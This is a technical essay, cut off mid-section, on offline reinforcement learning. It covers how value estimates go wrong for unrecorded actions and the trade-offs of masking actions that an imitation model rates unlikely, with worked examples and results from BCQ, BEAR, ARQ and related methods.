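# Limiting a reinforcement learner to actions an imitation model finds likely: safety, lost performance and the choice of threshold

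## Offline learning, imitation and errors in learned values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. Usually the program learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it has to find a good way of acting using only a fixed set of recorded behaviour, produced by people or by another program. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medicine as one example. A half-trained program can't be allowed to experiment on patients, but treatment histories already exist.

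The program can choose actions that rarely appear in the records because it overestimates their value. One remedy is to train a second model to imitate the recorded behaviour, and to forbid any action to which this model assigns too low a probability. This rule is called a mask, and it is applied before the program picks the best remaining action. Judging the rule requires knowing how value estimates go wrong and what an imitation model's probabilities mean.

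### States, actions and values

A state describes the situation at one moment. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) uses intensive-care records of sepsis patients, in which a state consists of a patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. An action is what the decision-maker does next, here one of 25 combinations of doses of two drugs. A reward is a numerical score for what follows, positive if the patient improves or survives and negative if the patient gets worse or dies.

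A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, which for sepsis is the doctors' policy. A value function, Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for a little less.

Q-learning is the standard way to learn such a function. Each record has four parts: a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From these the algorithm computes a target and moves Q(s, a) towards it:

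target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The first term comes from the records, while the second comes from the value function that is still being trained. Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′, whether or not anyone ever took them there.

### Why the maximum favours overestimates

Suppose every action in some state has a true value of 50, and the estimates of those values have random errors that average to zero. The highest estimate is almost certainly too high, and the learner uses that estimate to compute its target.

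Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite an older result on the size of this overestimate. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, and there are m actions, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). With errors of up to 10 points and no discounting (γ = 1), the excess is up to 3.3 points for two actions and 9.2 for the 25 drug combinations, which is nearly the largest error possible. They also proved that, whatever the source of the errors, the highest estimate is too high if the actions' true values are equal and the estimates average to that value but aren't all correct.

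A learner that can act can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a poor reward and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that overestimates may even help such a learner by leading it to try new actions. A learner limited to a fixed dataset cannot make this correction if the action is missing from the data, because it has no record of a poor result that would lower the estimate.

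Fujimoto and colleagues named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and traced them to several causes. The simplest is missing data, since the network's value estimate can be arbitrarily wrong for an action that never occurs near a given state. Estimates for rare actions are also unreliable. When outcomes vary by chance, a few records give a biased estimate of what the action leads to. And because training samples the records evenly, the network fits common actions closely and rare ones loosely, even if the new policy would take the rare ones all the time.

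### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot works in three rooms in a row. In room 1 it can deliver its parcel for 12 points, which ends the run, or move on to room 2 for 0 points. From room 2 it can only move on to room 3, where it can deliver the parcel for 10 points or open a hatch. The records contain many examples of every action except opening the hatch, which never occurs. Opening it ruins the parcel and ends the run with 0 points. The network must still output a value for opening it, and that value happens to be 20. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

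| Action | True value | Learned value | Learned value with the hatch masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 3: deliver | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Room 3: open the hatch | 0 | 20 | removed |
| Room 2: go on | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Room 1: go on | 8.1 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Room 1: deliver | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The robot should deliver in room 1. Following the learned values, it instead goes on twice, opens the hatch and earns nothing, which is worse than any recorded run.

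The two actions in room 1 are ranked in the wrong order, even though both have plenty of records, because of an action two rooms away that nobody ever took. Checking the values against the records wouldn't reveal the mistake, since 16.2 is exactly what the formula gives and the training error on every recorded step is therefore zero. The mask has to apply inside the target as well as when the robot acts. If it blocked the hatch only when the robot acted, the robot would still leave room 1 because of the 16.2, and would collect 10 points late instead of 12 at once.

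*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of this arithmetic. The error in a value after one round of training is at most the fresh fitting error plus γ times the previous round's largest error, averaged over next states. In the three rooms the excess shrinks as it passes back, from 10 to 9 to 8.1, but errors in a neural network can grow instead. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that networks are smooth, so raising the values of neighbouring actions can also raise the value of the untried one. This raises the next targets, and the cycle repeats.

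Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a simulated one-legged robot using DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous movements. In one test, two agents learned simultaneously from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, all the data came from a trained expert, and the agent learning from it soon began to choose non-expert actions whose values it overestimated. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. Kumar and colleagues, using a different algorithm and a simulated running robot, found that actual returns were negative while value estimates were enormous and positive. A larger dataset did not fix this, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the explanation.

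These are small simulated tasks from 2018 and 2019, but researchers still describe the problem the same way. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) starts from the problem that extrapolated values enter the targets and spread through learning. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt and colleagues adapted to deep networks, is only a partial remedy. It uses one value function to choose the action and another to score it, which works well when the two make different mistakes. But neither function has any data on the hatch, so the second can't be relied on to correct the first's error there.

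### Behaviour cloning

The imitation model is trained by a much simpler procedure, behaviour cloning, which uses the records to learn to predict the action from the state. The training loss for each record is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded action. This is the cross-entropy loss, which is also used to train language models to predict the next word.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose doctors saw one kind of patient 100 times and chose dose A 70 times, dose B 27 times and dose C 3 times. The best possible model outputs 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. The 0.03 measures only how often doctors chose C for such patients. We can't tell from it whether C worked, or even whether every doctor chooses C occasionally or a few specialists always do.

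The cloning loss doesn't include rewards. A dose that saved a patient counts the same as one that killed a patient, so training doesn't push the model to outperform its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made this precise for an idealised setting with unlimited data and demonstrators who contribute equally. In that setting, the trained model is the average of the demonstrators, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed that of the best demonstrator.

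They also found an exception, in which cloning outperforms its demonstrators, but only by removing their inconsistent errors. A model sampled at low temperature nearly always outputs its likeliest option. This amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, which removes their blunders if those blunders differ. Sampled this way, a chess model that Zhang and colleagues trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500. The gain depends on the demonstrators, though. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such improvement, and a blunder that most players share would win the vote.

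Even so, Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe cloning as the main basis of large-scale robot control today. In their simulated manipulation tasks, success generally held up or kept rising long after the model had begun to overfit, that is, while its loss on unseen demonstrations was getting worse. Their models generate continuous motions and don't list a probability for each action, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a mask. But it suggests that good performance doesn't prove an imitator has the behaviour policy's probabilities right.

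Raghu and colleagues measured those probabilities on the sepsis records. They compared each model's output with how doctors had treated similar patients in data held back from training, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The neural network scored 0.21 for the mildest cases and 0.43 for the most severe, where data were scarcest, and some of its wrong predictions were confident. A simple model that looks up the most similar past patients scored 0.13 and 0.20. The comparison somewhat favors the look-up model, because the reference probabilities also came from looking up similar patients, but this is unlikely to explain why the network did worse on severe cases than on mild ones.

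### Support, and why it needs a cut-off

The support of the behaviour policy in a state is the set of actions it takes there with non-zero probability. In theory, the data can include any of these actions but no others.

A neural network cannot show which actions the behaviour policy never takes. Its last step is normally the softmax function, which turns a raw score z for each action into a probability by computing e^z and dividing by the sum over all actions. Since e^z is always positive, every action gets a positive probability. Scores of 5, 3 and −5 become roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. Further training can lower the last number but never bring it to zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) notes that people who want zeros commonly set a threshold and cut off whatever falls below it. Language models have the same property, and *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026)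 explains that softmax leaves every token in the vocabulary some chance of selection. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, can output exact zeros, but it computes them from the same learned scores with a different formula, so a zero does not prove that the behaviour policy never takes the action.

In a working program, which actions count as supported by the data depends on a chosen threshold. Kumar and colleagues use an absolute threshold, ε. The learner may take only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is greater than ε, but it may use those actions in any proportion. The alternative is a relative threshold, τ, which compares each action's probability with that of the most likely action in the same state. If the most likely action has probability 0.40 and τ is 0.3, the learner excludes every action with probability below 0.12. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained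 Q-learning also limits the learner to actions that resemble those in the data.

Kumar and colleagues' analysis shows that raising the cut-off ε excludes more actions with unreliable values but may also exclude the best policy.

### Three ways for the data to stop fitting

Researchers use "distribution shift" to mean several different things, and masking the actions an imitation model finds unlikely affects some of them more than others.

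Policy shift means acting differently from the data, as when the learner pulls out at a junction where the instructor always waited. State shift means reaching situations that aren't in the data. For example, the learner takes an unusual turning and ends up on a mountain road that the instructor never used. In an environment change, actions have different effects from those on record. The learner might brake at the usual junction just as the instructor did, but the road is now icy.

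Levine and colleagues explain why policy shift causes errors before state shift does. During training, the algorithm evaluates only states that occur in the records, so state shift cannot corrupt the targets. But the targets use the action with the highest estimated value, which may be one that the records don't contain. State shift begins when the finished policy is in use, and the imitation model must then also produce probabilities for states unlike any it trained on. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use.

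*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that cover a new policy poorly from an environment whose workings have changed. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments it examines, no method performed best under every kind of change. Evidence that a mask prevents the hatch mistake therefore doesn't show that it helps on ice.

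### What a low probability leaves open

The imitation model gives the hatch a probability close to zero, which has at least three possible explanations. The people who steered the robot may have known that the hatch ruins parcels and avoided it. The hatch may be a new and excellent shortcut that nobody had learned to use. If opening it were really worth 30 points, going on from room 1 would be worth 24.3, twice the value of delivering there, and the mask would prevent the robot from gaining that value. Or the hatch may be missing from the records by chance, since an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in a hundred will be absent from 100 records of a state about 37 per cent of the time.

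An action may be rare because it is bad, because it is good but unfamiliar, or by accident. The records and the action's probability are the same in all three cases, so a mask based on probability treats them alike. The dispute over masks is about how much performance this loses and how much danger it avoids. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to sort unfamiliar actions into beneficial and detrimental ones, so that a learner can keep the beneficial ones. In one of its checks, the learned value function assigns higher values to the actions that the method labels beneficial. But masks seemed necessary in the first place because of errors in that function's values for unfamiliar actions.

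## The case for allowing only actions the imitation model finds likely

Advocates of the mask argue that the learner can't tell whether a rare action is good or bad, because its value estimate for an action like opening the hatch is only a guess. They conclude that the learner should choose among actions whose values can be checked against the records.

Fujimoto and colleagues turned this argument into an algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). They gave the learner three aims: choose actions close to the recorded ones, reach states for which data exist, and maximise value. They put the first aim above the others because without it the learner can't estimate how well an action meets the other two.

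### From recorded actions to likely actions

If a problem is small enough to list every state and action in a table, the constraint needs no imitation model. The learner may take an action in a state only if that exact pair occurs in the records. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, when each action always has the same effect and the records consist of complete runs, such a learner converges to the best policy that uses only recorded pairs. From any recorded state, it therefore does at least as well as the behaviour policy. One record per pair is enough because a repeat would give the same result. The delivery robot with its hatch masked is an example.

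The guarantee weakens when outcomes vary by chance, because an exact estimate may then need infinitely many records. A rule that allows any action found in the records would allow a dose that one doctor tried once, on a patient who happened to recover. The same rule would forbid almost all of a robot's possible motor commands, because these vary continuously and are unlikely to match a recorded command exactly.

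BCQ replaces the lookup with an imitation model that generates actions. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into new examples resembling its training data. To choose an action, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It draws ten candidate actions from the imitation model.
2. A small extra network adjusts each candidate, by at most a fixed amount Φ, towards a higher estimated value.
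3. The value function scores the adjusted candidates, and the learner takes the best.

BCQ computes the training target with the same procedure, but it trains two value networks and scores each candidate by adding three quarters of the lower estimate to one quarter of the higher. Estimates of 10 and 20, for example, give 12.5. This lowers the value of candidates on which the two networks disagree. Because disagreement is more common where data are scarce, the weighting steers the learner back towards familiar states.

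The number of candidates and the size of Φ determine how close the algorithm is to imitation or to ordinary Q-learning. It only imitates when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and it becomes Q-learning when it has unlimited candidates and a Φ as wide as the whole range of actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ with imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated running and hopping robots, using four kinds of data. Two used the set-ups from their DDPG tests, with data collected by an agent that was still learning in one and by a trained expert in the other. The third kind was everything an agent did during a million steps of training with heavy random noise. The fourth was 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and had noise in its other actions.

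BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four datasets. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the clean expert data, where there was nothing to improve. The noisy expert data is the most informative case, because BCQ did far better there than its demonstrator. An imitator that used the same generator without a value function did poorly, so much of BCQ's ability to tell expert actions from random ones must have come from the value function. Advocates want this division of labour, in which imitation proposes plausible actions and learned values choose among them.

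Two smaller experiments test the mechanism. On expert data, Fujimoto and colleagues varied Φ and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The further the learner could move from the generated actions, the worse it performed and the less stable its value estimates became. They also tried replacing the imitation model with several value networks and avoiding actions on which the networks disagreed. With four or ten networks the value estimates became stable, but the policy still departed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Disagreement between value networks was a poor indicator of whether an action was in the data, at least on this task.

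BCQ can also learn without a skilled demonstrator. It learned to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-jointed arm after training on 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour. But ordinary reinforcement learning also succeeded at both tasks, because random behaviour covers such small problems quite thoroughly.

### The rule for a fixed list of actions

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) adapted BCQ to problems with a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons of a video game. An imitation model for such a problem outputs a probability for every action, so the learner can apply a threshold directly, without generating candidate actions or adjusting them.

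Call the imitation model G, and write G(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. Each round of training takes a small batch of records (s, a, r, s′) and runs through five steps:

1. G outputs a probability for every action in the next state s′.
2. The learner divides each probability by the largest one in that state, and keeps the actions whose ratio exceeds the relative threshold τ.
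3. Among the actions it has kept, the learner finds the one with the highest estimated value. Call it a′.
4. The learner computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′) and moves Q(s, a) towards it. As in double Q-learning, one copy of the value network picks a′ and an older copy scores it.
5. G trains on the same batch, by the cross-entropy loss, to predict the recorded action a from s.

When it acts, the learner applies the same filter to the current state:

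chosen action = the a with the highest Q(s, a), among those with G(a|s) / max G(·|s) > τ

Dividing by the largest probability makes the threshold adapt to the state. If doctors used all 25 dose combinations equally often for some kind of patient, each would have probability 0.04, and an absolute cut-off of 0.05 would forbid every treatment. The relative rule would permit them all, because each ratio would be 1. For any τ below 1, the relative rule always permits the most likely action.

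At τ = 0, the threshold allows every action, because softmax never outputs zero, and the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, the threshold allows only the most likely action and any that are nearly as likely, so the learner becomes an imitator. (At exactly 1, the strict inequality would exclude even the most likely action.) Like the chess model sampled at low temperature, this imitator takes the most common action and drops the rarer ones.

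Two details of the training probably make the mask looser than τ alone would suggest. Fujimoto and colleagues penalise large raw scores in G, which evens out its probabilities and makes rare actions look a little less rare. They also train G and Q together from the start. An untrained G gives all actions similar probabilities, so in the early rounds nearly every action passes the mask and the targets have little protection. Later rounds can correct much of the resulting error because the learner keeps recomputing its targets.

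### Four actions and three thresholds

Suppose that in some state the imitation model and the value function give these numbers:

| Action | Imitation probability | Ratio to the likeliest | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 6 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.34 | 8 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.06 | 12 |

The behaviour policy takes the less valuable actions more often, so a learner could improve on it. Action D has the highest estimate and the fewest records, perhaps three out of a hundred. Suppose the estimates for A, B and C are right, and D's true value is either 12 or 1.

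| Threshold τ | Permitted actions | Choice | Result if D is worth 12 | Result if D is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B, C, D | D | 12 | 1 |
| 0.3 | A, B, C | C | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | A, B | B | 6 | 6 |

At τ = 0.3 the mask rules out D, so the learner takes C and earns 8 points. That is 4 points fewer than D would earn if the learner's estimate of 12 is right, and 7 more if D is worth only 1. If p is the probability that D is worth 12, taking D earns 12p + 1(1 − p) points on average, which equals 8 when p = 7/11, or about 0.64. The mask therefore raises the average score if the estimate for D has less than about a 64 per cent chance of being right.

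Advocates have two reasons to doubt that it can. The estimate rests on about three records, and the learner singled it out because it was the highest of four, which makes it more likely than the others to be too high. The advocates' case is much stronger when mistakes are severe. If a wrong D lost 50 points instead of earning 1, the learner would need to be about 94 per cent sure that D was right.

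At τ = 0.5 the fallback is B, with 6 points, and the break-even probability drops to 5/11, about 0.45. This stricter mask also excludes action C, whose estimate is based on a reasonable number of records, so it scores 2 points less than the mask at 0.3, whatever D is worth.

The mask performs none of these calculations, so it would exclude D whether the estimate were 8.5 or 1,200, and whether the worst outcome were mild or fatal. Its defenders can reply that this is intentional, because the mask is there to guard against the value estimates.

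As with the delivery robot, the same rule has to apply inside the training target, even if D really is worth 12. Suppose that in the previous state the learner can stop and collect 8 points, or move forward for no immediate reward to the state with the four actions. The discount factor is 0.9. With the mask at 0.3 both in the target and when the learner acts, the target uses C's 8 points, so moving forward is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the learner correctly stops. If the mask applies only when the learner acts, the target uses D's 12 points and moving forward looks worth 10.8. The learner then moves forward and has to take C because D is forbidden, so it gets a discounted value of 7.2 instead of the 8 points from stopping.

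If the target isn't masked, the learner's value estimates can depend on actions it won't be allowed to take. A masked target gives the value of the policy the learner will follow.

A relative threshold can also leave the learner only one allowed action. If the most likely action has probability p, all the others together have 1 − p, so none of them can have a ratio above (1 − p)/p. This bound is below the threshold τ when p exceeds 1/(1 + τ), which is about 0.95 for τ = 0.05, 0.77 for τ = 0.3 and 0.67 for τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.3, the learner must therefore copy the behaviour policy in any state where that policy takes one action more than 77 per cent of the time, regardless of the learner's value estimates. The same can happen when the top probability is lower. If one action has probability 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each, the ten have ratios of only 0.1 and are all excluded at τ = 0.3.

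### The Atari test

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the discrete rule on nine Atari games. They partly trained DQN, a standard game-playing agent, over 10 million steps of ordinary play, then fixed it and had it play another 10 million steps to produce the dataset. In 80 per cent of its games the agent pressed a random button 20 per cent of the time, and in the rest 0.1 per cent of the time. The offline learners had only these records, without access to the agent's policy. BCQ used τ = 0.3 in every game.

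BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games. Even the best of the three ordinary Q-learning methods generally scored below the noisy agent that had collected the data. A method that penalises departure from an imitation model often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged. The best-performing methods also had stable value estimates, which fits the claim that performance here depends on controlling extrapolation error.

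But on most games BCQ only matched the data-collecting agent playing without its random button presses. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning from fixed data.

The 77 per cent limit could explain this, although they don't say so. Across the whole dataset the agent acted at random about 16 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2, plus a little more from the less noisy games). With 18 possible joystick actions, random choice gives each one a probability of roughly 0.9 per cent, while the agent's preferred action gets about 85 per cent in total. The ratio is about 0.01. With only four actions it's about 0.05, still far below the 0.3 threshold. Even in states that only the noisier games reach, the agent takes its preferred action more than 80 per cent of the time, which is still above the limit. An accurate imitation model would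 therefore exclude nearly every exploratory action and leave the learner to copy the agent's preferred one.

Only the exploratory actions in the dataset could show the learner something the agent didn't already do. In an 18-action game, τ would have to fall to about 0.01 to allow them. The learner probably still had some choice in practice, because an imitation model can't always predict which of two similar actions the agent prefers, and in those states it splits its probability between them.

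Fujimoto and colleagues didn't compare BCQ with a plain imitation model, so their test can't show how much of BCQ's score came from its learned values and how much from copying the agent's most frequent action. It does show that the mask kept BCQ from collapsing as the ordinary methods did on the same records.

The lead over those methods also depends on how narrow the data is. Another team had reported good results from ordinary Q-learning on a far more varied dataset of 50 million steps from an agent's entire training history. Fujimoto and colleagues collected their data with a single fixed policy because real systems usually run one policy for a long time, which makes their test more relevant to such systems.

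### Matching the support and leaving the probabilities free

If a mask mostly reproduces the behaviour policy, its advocates need to explain how a constrained learner can do better than that policy. In the 2019 paper that introduced BEAR, Kumar and colleagues answer this by distinguishing two constraints. One keeps the learner's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy. The other only keeps the learner within the policy's support, as set by the threshold ε.

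The difference is greatest when the behaviour policy is nearly random. Random data may cover every action well enough for the learner to identify the best one, and a learner that only has to stay within the policy's support can then take that action every time. If it has to resemble the policy instead, it will also act nearly at random.

Kumar and colleagues proved a bound on how far a constrained learner can end up below the best possible policy. Let Π be the set of policies that the constraint allows. In the long run:

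shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C(Π) × δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × α(Π) ]

In the first term in the brackets, δ is the fitting error of the value function, averaged over recorded states under whichever allowed policy makes it largest. C(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can take the learner from the recorded states. It equals 1 if Π contains only the behaviour policy, and can be infinite if some allowed policy reaches states that the data never cover.

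The second term accounts for good policies that the constraint excludes. α(Π) is the most that restricting the next action lowers any true one-step target. If action D in the example is really worth 12 and the mask allows only C, worth 8, the target for moving into that state falls by 0.9 × (12 − 8) = 3.6, so α(Π) is at least 3.6.

A wider set Π raises the first term and lowers the second, and the threshold ε controls both. For a set defined by such a threshold, Kumar and colleagues also bounded C(Π):

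C(Π) ≤ C(β) × [ 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε)) ]

Here β is the behaviour policy, and f(ε) is the share of the data made up by the least-visited state that permitted actions can lead to. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and C(β) = 1, C(Π) is at most about 87 if that share is a tenth, and at most about 856 if it is a hundredth. A single permitted action that leads to a state nearly absent from the data can therefore greatly weaken the guarantee for the whole set.

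These formulas are too loose to give a usable threshold. With γ = 0.99, the value in the Atari test, the bound multiplies the data term by 9,900 and the exclusion term α(Π) by 100, and both multipliers describe a worst case. But the bound does show that the trade-off is real and that neither extreme is safe in general. The data term can grow without limit if there is no mask, and the exclusion term includes whatever improvement the learner forgoes if only the behaviour policy is allowed.

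A small grid world shows the same thing. The learner has to travel from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the recorded policy heads for the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Without a constraint, large errors spread from the rarely visited squares into the well-recorded ones. When the learner only evaluates the recorded policy, the errors stay small but it heads for the wrong corner. A moderate support constraint confines most of the error to the rarely visited squares and still lets the learner head for the correct corner.

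For robots, BEAR approximates the support constraint by comparing a few of the learner's actions with a few recorded ones. With so few samples, the comparison mostly measures whether the two sets cover the same region rather than how often each action occurs. Kumar and colleagues support this with simulations, but acknowledge that reliable support matching for many-dimensional actions remains an open problem.

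Their main experiment used a million steps from a partly trained policy for each simulated robot. BEAR consistently outperformed both BCQ and unconstrained learning, and BCQ often did no better than plain imitation. BEAR also did well on both random and near-optimal data. BCQ did well on the near-optimal data but poorly on the random data. Unconstrained learning often did well on the random data, because no action was missing from it, but failed on the near-optimal data.

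This criticism concerns the continuous version of BCQ, with its ten candidates, and doesn't carry over directly to the discrete mask. When the behaviour policy chooses uniformly, all the ratios are close to 1, so every action passes and the learner is free to find the best one. The discrete rule is a support constraint in Kumar and colleagues' sense, since it imposes no preference among the actions it permits. However, it can exclude useful but uncommon actions when another action dominates the data. In the example, a relative threshold of 0.3 removes the best-looking action, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.02 would keep all four.

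### The argument for an explicit imitation model

After 2019 many researchers tried to get the same protection without an imitation model, for instance by training the value function to be pessimistic about unrecorded actions. They worried that an imitation model would make mistakes when the recorded behaviour was complicated. Goo and Niekum (2022) defended the explicit model in *Know Your Boundaries*. They argue that in an indirect method the constraint is hard to separate from the instability of value learning, and users have to tune it carefully. An imitation model is trained separately, by ordinary supervised learning, and the learner can then use it as a fixed reference.

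They write the mask as a penalty p(s, a) that the learner subtracts from its value estimates:

p(s, a) = 0 if β(a|s) ≥ ε, and infinity otherwise

This form makes it possible to compare the mask with gentler penalties. Goo and Niekum proved that, when a learner is also rewarded for varying its actions, subtracting a penalty p has the same effect as pulling the policy towards a reference distribution proportional to e^(−p). For the mask, e^(−p) is 1 for every permitted action and 0 for the rest. In the four-action example at τ = 0.3, the reference therefore gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero, whereas the behaviour policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.17.

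The mask treats all the actions it allows equally, however common they are in the records. This matters when good behaviour makes up only a small part of those records. A penalty based on the behaviour policy's own probabilities favours common actions, so it can lead the learner to choose a mediocre action over a rarer, better one.

Goo and Niekum's algorithm, action-restricted Q-learning (ARQ), first trains a powerful generative imitation model. For each recorded state, it generates 30 actions and discards any whose likelihood under the model is below e^−5, about 0.007. Value learning then considers only the remaining actions. For continuous actions, this cutoff is a density, so it can't be compared with a threshold on button probabilities.

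One of their comparisons is relevant to whether the restriction needs to be part of training. They scored three agents on six datasets of a simulated four-legged robot walking through mazes, with 100 points per dataset representing expert performance. The imitation model alone scored 121 points in total. Choosing among its samples with a value function for the behaviour policy only raised the total to 215. ARQ, which looks for the best permitted action whenever it computes a training target, reached 327.

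The middle agent computes its targets without searching for the best action, so they never include the 12 points of action D. It differs in this respect from a Q-learner that applies its mask too late. However, it can't plan several improvements in a row, which matters in a maze where the best route combines pieces of different recorded walks. On a set of robot-arm tasks, which need less of this planning, it scored 749 and ARQ scored 750.

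Those totals also show how much a better imitator can achieve by itself. On the task of hanging a tool on a frame, an older imitation method scored 29, Goo and Niekum's imitation model 70, and their full algorithm 71. Their results support the claim that explicit imitation is practical, but on some tasks they are better evidence for good imitation than for adding a value function and a mask.

### How often an unrestricted learner leaves the data

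The strength of this argument depends on how often an unrestricted learner chooses unsupported actions. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, which studies what users can do with a policy that has passed its checks and cannot be retrained. Their fixed policy is an imitation model, and they counted how often different methods of choosing actions selected one to which the model gave a probability below a threshold ε.

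| How the agent chooses | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The imitation model itself | 0.19% | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| The highest estimated value | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99.86% |

The agent that maximised estimated value chose actions outside the support almost every time. The rate was the same at all three thresholds, so a slightly lower ε would not have allowed these actions. The actions the agent selected also had very high estimated values. The lowest was 0.0297, nearly as high as the highest estimate for any recorded action, 0.0305.

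These counts rely on the imitation model's predictions, and the true behaviour policy may have taken some of these actions more often than the model predicts. The counts also don't show whether the actions were bad. A separate experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives better evidence of harm. In simulated robots, they shifted each of the imitation policy's actions in the direction that raised the estimated value fastest. Over 12 combinations of robot and goal, the average return fell from 1,507 to 438. With a gentler shift, the agent beat the unmodified policy in 3 of the 12 cases and scored more than 100 points below it in 7. The shift often made the agent fall over early, particularly in the hopping robots.

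The damage depended heavily on the value function. When Hossain and colleagues used value functions trained to be cautious about unrecorded actions, the averages were 1,356 and 1,438. Both are still below the unmodified policy's average, but the gap is small enough that a mask may not be the only remedy.

### Candidates and latent noise in place of a threshold

Newer methods often keep the learner within the imitation model's support without computing any action's probability. In the simplest, best-of-N selection, the learner draws N actions from the imitation model and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Continuous BCQ, an earlier method, did this with ten actions.

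The number of candidates, N, works as a soft threshold. An action with probability q appears at least once among N independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For action D, with q = 0.03, this is 26 per cent for 10 draws, 60 per cent for 30 and 95 per cent for 100. If the learner overestimates D, it will take D whenever it appears. Best-of-N therefore makes rare mistakes less frequent but doesn't forbid them, and a larger N lets more of them through. In a run that passes through a hundred such states, a learner with ten candidates would take D about 26 times.

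Latent steering uses the generative model differently. The model's decoder turns a state and some random numbers, the latent noise, into an action. Ordinary imitation draws the noise at random, but in latent steering a second policy chooses it from the values that the random draw could have produced. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the decoder maps every permitted noise value to a supported action, this policy can't leave the support, however it is trained. It can still select a rare action every time by always picking the noise that produces it. *LASER* restricts the noise to a ball, which is much easier to enforce than a limit on the behaviour policy's complicated action probabilities.

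The guarantee depends on the decoder, and LASER's decoder can be expected to make some errors because its output changes continuously with the noise. If the recorded drivers always steered either left or right around an obstacle, some noise values between those that produce these two actions must produce one that steers straight at it. Random draws would almost never select those noise values, but a policy that searches for actions with high estimated value could find such a noise value and use it every time. A mask that checks likelihoods, as in ARQ, would reject the resulting action.

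Zhang and colleagues found a different problem in a simple navigation task with a wall. The policy stayed within the support but still got stuck, because its choices had gathered around a false peak in the value function, at actions that the data did contain. To fix this, they reward the policy for varying its choices, which makes it less dependent on any one estimate and smooths the value function during training. With this addition, LASER achieved at least 95 per cent of the best method's success rate in 34 of 40 robot and navigation settings, without changing its own hyperparameters between them. On the noisier datasets, LASER and an earlier latent-steering method had the two highest average success rates, which supports the advocates' claim that a support constraint leaves the policy room to improve.

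Every method in this family can still choose an action whose value is overestimated. A mask removes the actions with the least reliable value estimates, but the learner then takes the highest remaining estimate, which can also be wrong. The mask also allows dangerous actions if they are common in the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues warn that "support constraints alone do not guarantee safe behavior", because the recorded behaviour may itself be unsafe.

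## The case for counting data instead of trusting imitation probabilities

Advocates of counting argue that the reliability of an action's value estimate depends on the number of records behind it, whereas masks based on an imitation model treat a low probability as a sign of unreliability. Suppose the records contain two visits to a state, and the behaviour policy took one action on the first visit and a different action on the second. Each action has a probability of 0.5, but its value estimate rests on a single outcome. In another state, the policy took an action on 500 of 50,000 visits. That action has a probability of only 0.01, but 500 outcomes are usually plenty for estimating its value.

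A relative threshold of 0.3 gets both cases wrong. In the first state, if the policy took a different action on each of the two visits, both actions are equally likely and both pass. In the second state, the mask excludes the action with 500 records if any other action has a probability above about 0.033.

The number of records of an action is the number of visits to the state multiplied by the action's share of them:

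n(s, a) = n(s) × β(a|s)

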